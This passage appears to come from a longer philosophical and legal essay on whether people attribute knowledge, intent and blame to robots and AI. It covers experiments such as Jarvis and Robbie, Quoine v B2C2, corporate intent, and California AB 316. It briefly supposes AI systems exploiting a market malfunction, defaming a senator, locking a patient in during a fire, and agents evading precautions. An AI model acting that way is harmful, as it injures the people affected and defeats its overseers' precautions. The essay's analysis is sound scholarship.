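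The story also included the sentence "Jarvis knows this" in the versions where Jarvis knew of the danger, so participants who later agreed that the robot knew may only have been reporting what they had read. They could agree without believing that robots know anything, just as a reader of *Winnie-the-Pooh* can agree that Pooh likes honey without believing that toy bears like anything.

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), provide better evidence that people take some care over such judgments. Their 347 participants read about Jarvis the robot again. This time Jarvis was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. There were three versions of the robot:

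- The simplest had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health.
- The second had those concepts as well. It could also hold conversations, and it formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking.
- The third also had something like emotions. For example, it learned "distress" by associating the word with a low battery.

Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it much less. Adding imitation emotions to the third robot made no clear difference compared with the second. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to see a robot as blameworthy once it can reason about human minds. But the second robot also had the concepts of pollution and health, which the first lacked, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

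Either way, the participants didn't treat "knew" as an empty figure of speech. They seem to have reasoned that a robot with no concept of health can't know that it is endangering anyone's. This is close to Semler's view that a moral agent needs moral concepts but not feelings. Yet they thought it was about equally wrong for each of the three robots to use the fertiliser. They were apparently willing to call an action wrong even when they didn't think the robot deserved much blame for it, which is roughly how Floridi would separate accountability from responsibility.

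### Asking about minds directly

People can attribute mental states to a robot and still deny that it has a mind when asked directly. Stuart and Kneer report a study by Banks in which participants credited robots and humans with the same mental states when both behaved in the same way, but about 60% said no when she asked whether a particular robot had a mind. In another study, participants accepted that AI systems could make art but refused to ascribe artistic intentions to them.

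Gary (2014), in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, found a similar split in judgments about fairness. In her experiments, adults met a humanoid robot called Robovie, or watched a video of it, as it worked on a creative task with a person. They gave the robot some credit for the result, and saw it as more of an agent if they believed it was acting by itself than if they believed someone was controlling it remotely. In the last of the four studies, with 48 adults, participants said that Robovie could be in an unfair situation but couldn't experience unfairness.

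These answers can be consistent. Many people would call it unfair for a person to lose the credit for her work, even if she never found out and so never felt wronged. But nobody who gives both answers has decided that the robot has a mind like ours.

The philosopher Datteri (2025) thinks researchers have been too quick to assume that people can attribute mental states to robots without believing those states are real. In his view, attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it. Someone who talks about a robot's beliefs only to predict what it will do is therefore accepting an assumption, as we might accept a premise for the sake of argument, rather than attributing a belief.

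Partly this is a proposal about how to use the word "attribute". But it also exposes a gap in the experiments, since researchers can't tell from a mark on a seven-point scale whether the participant believed the statement or merely went along with it. Datteri distinguishes several views that could lead to the same mark. A participant may think the robot really has beliefs, may think that something non-mental in the robot makes talk of its beliefs true, may treat the beliefs as part of a story, or may have no opinion. Researchers could separate these views with follow-up questions, such as whether the robot would still know about the pollution if nobody ever described it as knowing.

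Sullins relies on observers who talk as though a robot had intentions, and these experiments suggest that such observers are easy to find. But people who talk this way aren't necessarily taking Dennett's stance, which treats a system as a rational agent. Datteri (2026) points out that people may ascribe mental states to a robot and still expect it to act irrationally.

### Children and the broken tower

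In most of these experiments, nobody was visibly operating the robot. Lopez-Mobilia (2015), in *Children's Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot*, varied whether someone was, in a study of 34 five-year-olds and 33 seven-year-olds. Each child met Robbie, a robot about two feet tall. For half the children, an adult held a controller connected to Robbie by a green cable and said things like "I'm making Robbie stand up." For the others, there was no cable, and the adult only described what Robbie was doing.

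The children then saw a tower of blocks. They were told that another child had built it and wanted to show it to friends. Robbie walked over and punched the tower down. In a different room, an interviewer asked whose fault it was, who had been bad and who should get into trouble. She also asked whether Robbie could think, feel and do things on purpose. The children answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

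| | Robbie seemed to move by itself | An adult seemed to control Robbie |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie has thoughts, feelings and intentions | 1.54 | 0.97 |
| Robbie knocked the tower down on purpose | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Robbie is to blame | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| The adult is to blame | 0.35 | 1.68 |

The cable gave the children another explanation of what Robbie did, and they ascribed less of a mind to Robbie. We should expect this if people turn to intentional explanations when they have no better ones. The result also fits Sullins's autonomy test, which excludes remote-controlled robots.

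But the children blamed Robbie almost as much when the adult was in control, and they blamed the adult as well. Of the 34 children who saw the controller, 27 held both at least partly responsible, compared with 9 of the 33 who didn't see one.

Lopez-Mobilia argues that the robot's apparent independence did affect blame indirectly. Children who saw Robbie move by itself were more likely to think it could do things on purpose, and children who thought this blamed it more. But children's beliefs about Robbie's intentions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in blame, and the estimate of the indirect effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The procedure may also have blurred the comparison. With most of the children, the adult who said she was making Robbie stand and walk fell silent when it hit the tower, so some may have thought Robbie threw the punch without being told to.

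### Does blaming the machine excuse its owner?

Dennett's discussion of HAL raised the worry that blaming a machine might excuse the people behind it. The children's answers suggest that it needn't, since most of those who saw the controller blamed both the controller and the robot. But when the adult was in control, the more a child thought that Robbie could think, the less she blamed the adult.

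Kneer and Stuart looked for the same effect in adults by asking about the farming company that owned Jarvis. Participants judged the company more reckless, and its action more wrong, when it put the simplest robot in charge of its fields. They also seemed to blame the company more, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from owners to sophisticated robots.

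A simpler explanation is that people blame the company more when its choice of robot is more careless. A farmer who leaves a ten-year-old in charge of a tractor is more careless than one who leaves a trained driver in charge, and deserves more blame if someone gets hurt. We can say this without working out how much blame the driver deserves. Similarly, a company that lets a robot with no concept of human health choose its fertiliser is more careless than one that uses a better robot. To show that blame moves from the company to the robot, researchers would have to vary how guilty the robot seems while keeping the company's decision equally sensible.

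The purpose of blaming a robot also matters. Malle and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2015 that blame is a way of teaching. It gives someone who has broken a rule a reason not to break it again, so it can regulate a robot only if the robot can learn from it. They think this doesn't require the robot to have free will in any metaphysical sense. They say that most people understand free will as the capacity to choose and act without too many obstacles, and that a robot that uses what it knows to pursue its goals has that capacity.

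On this view, people can blame a robot without deciding whether it is conscious or metaphysically free, but they do assume that it can take criticism into account. Scolding a robot with a fixed program is pointless, and complaining to the manufacturer might work better.

### Why common usage can't settle the question

If a large survey found that 95% of people say chatbots know things, want things and deserve blame, that would be a discovery about people rather than about chatbots. English speakers used to call whales fish, and a survey then would have shown how they used the word without showing that whales had gills. The same limit applies to Stuart and Kneer's participants, who learned about Jarvis from a few sentences and could not examine it.

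The surveys can't show that people are wrong either. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people correctly see robots as pursuing goals but then mistakenly infer that robots have minds. They call this a performance error. But calling it an error assumes that robots lack the relevant mental states, which the experiment doesn't establish.

Usage does seem to settle what words mean. If nearly everyone says that a phone knows where it is, then perhaps "know" has a sense in which the phone does know, and a dictionary might eventually record it. But we would still have to ask whether this is the kind of knowledge that makes someone guilty. The word "liable" has different senses in this way, since it means legally responsible when a bank is liable for a debt but only likely when an umbrella is liable to break.

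Interpretivists can't appeal to the surveys either, because the surveys measure how many people are willing to treat a system as a believer, while interpretivists care how well doing so predicts its behaviour. To test this with iCub, researchers would have to ask people what the robot will do next and check whether those who thought about its desires were right more often.

### The price that a programmer chose

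Judges have to rule even when nobody has settled what machines know. In *Quoine v B2C2*, computer programs had made a contract, and the Singapore courts had to decide what a party to it knew.

In April 2017, after the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, the software that normally supplied its market with offers stopped working properly, leaving few offers available. A trading firm called B2C2 had a program on the exchange offering to sell the currency ether for 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's system was meanwhile closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought ether from B2C2 on their behalf because almost nobody else was selling. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that were worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

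Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. Roughly, a contract may be invalid if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew it. But no human on either side knew about these trades when the programs made them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

In 2020, a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal asked whether the person who wrote B2C2's program had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to profit from this. They considered his state of mind from when he wrote the program until it made the trades. He had set the price as a safeguard for times when the program had too little market data. The majority found that he didn't have the guilty knowledge Quoine needed to prove, so Quoine was in breach of contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked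 what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits a program that does only what its programmer specified, such as Block's lookup robot. The trial judge in *Quoine*, Simon Thorley, compared the trading programs to a kitchen blender and left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

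The judges in the majority therefore didn't have to decide whether any program could know anything. But they assumed that some person's knowledge could stand in for the program's, which may not be true of a program that learns. Suppose B2C2 had used a language model, and the model had worked out on its own that it could charge absurd prices whenever the exchange broke down. Nobody would have chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, and the engineers might truthfully say they had never thought of it. If we looked only at what the engineers knew, the firm could keep the money *because* its program could exploit the mistake without their help. Mance's question about a reasonable trader could still be answered in this case.

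### How a company can intend something

Courts have long attributed intentions to companies without deciding whether companies have minds. English courts traditionally look for a person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will" and treat that person's intention as the company's. In 2023, Parliament made it easier to convict companies of economic crimes by letting courts rely on the guilt of a wider group of senior managers. American federal courts go further and can usually convict a company of a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

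These rules may be a poor model for machines, even though Stuart and Kneer's participants judged the company much like the human. Each rule starts with a human who had the intention, and then ascribes it to the company as well. With a robot that acts in ways nobody planned, there may be no such person. Convicting the company is also meant to make an organisation with money answer for what its staff did. If a court convicted a robot instead, it would be punishing something that owns nothing, and the organisation with the money might escape punishment.

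### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose to avoid searching for a machine's intentions. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, but Ayres and Balkin think current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. If the law did nothing about this, people could escape liability by using a program to do what would be unlawful if they did it intentionally themselves.

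Ayres and Balkin suggest applying objective standards, which concern how someone behaved rather than what they were thinking. Courts already apply such standards to careless drivers. A driver who runs over a cyclist can't escape liability by proving that he meant no harm, because the question is whether he drove as carefully as a reasonable person would have. Another option is to presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of what it does. In either case, Ayres and Balkin place the legal duties on the people and companies that design and use AI programs, much as an employer answers for its employees.

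Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a voter that a senator took bribes. Under American law, a senator who sues for defamation must normally prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. No one at the chatbot's developer has seen the statement, so the senator will struggle to prove this. Under an objective standard, the court could instead ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from falsely accusing people of crimes.

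Ayres and Balkin's proposal would work equally well if the claim about machine intentions in its title were wrong. If the chatbot really meant to deceive the voter, the developer would still have had a duty to take reasonable steps.

American judges made it hard for politicians to sue for defamation because they wanted people to be able to criticise politicians without fear of being sued over an honest mistake. A developer that is liable for carelessness, however, might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians' conduct at all. The proposal also assumes that courts can say what reasonable care is, though they have had far less practice with chatbots than the century they have had with cars.

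A machine's apparent aims can still matter under an objective standard. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed to know what the agents were trying to do before they could say what OpenAI should fix. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable precautions may need the same information, because a confused system calls for different precautions than one that is trying to get around them.

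### "The AI did it by itself"

California's legislature approved Assembly Bill 316 in 2025, and the law has applied since 1 January 2026. Under it, a person or company sued for developing, modifying or using an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This would block the excuse that Sullins might seem to offer when he calls the programmers of autonomous robots only "somewhat responsible". If a care robot locks a patient's door during a fire, its manufacturer can't escape liability in California by arguing that the robot made the decision itself. A company doesn't gain this defence by removing the nurse who used to approve such decisions.

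The California law matters because one person's independent decision sometimes relieves others of responsibility for the harm that follows. If a shop sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer who later decides to stab someone, a court will normally treat the crime as his and not the shop's. If judges came to believe that AI systems make their own decisions, a manufacturer could argue that it is no more responsible than the shop. The legislature has ruled out this defense without denying that AI systems can act autonomously. The statute defines AI partly by its varying levels of autonomy, using the word as engineers do.

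Under the law, the injured person must still prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The argument about foresight could allow defendants to reintroduce part of the forbidden defence. A manufacturer that can't say "the robot decided to lock the door" may say instead that its engineers had no reason to expect a robot trained on good nursing to lock a door in a fire.

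Deborah Johnson would answer that a company that sells a robot it can't predict is already risking other people's safety. A court could accept this and treat the unpredictability as a reason for liability instead of an excuse. But the statute doesn't require it to, so judges will have to decide how much a company should foresee about a machine whose behaviour surprises even its builders.
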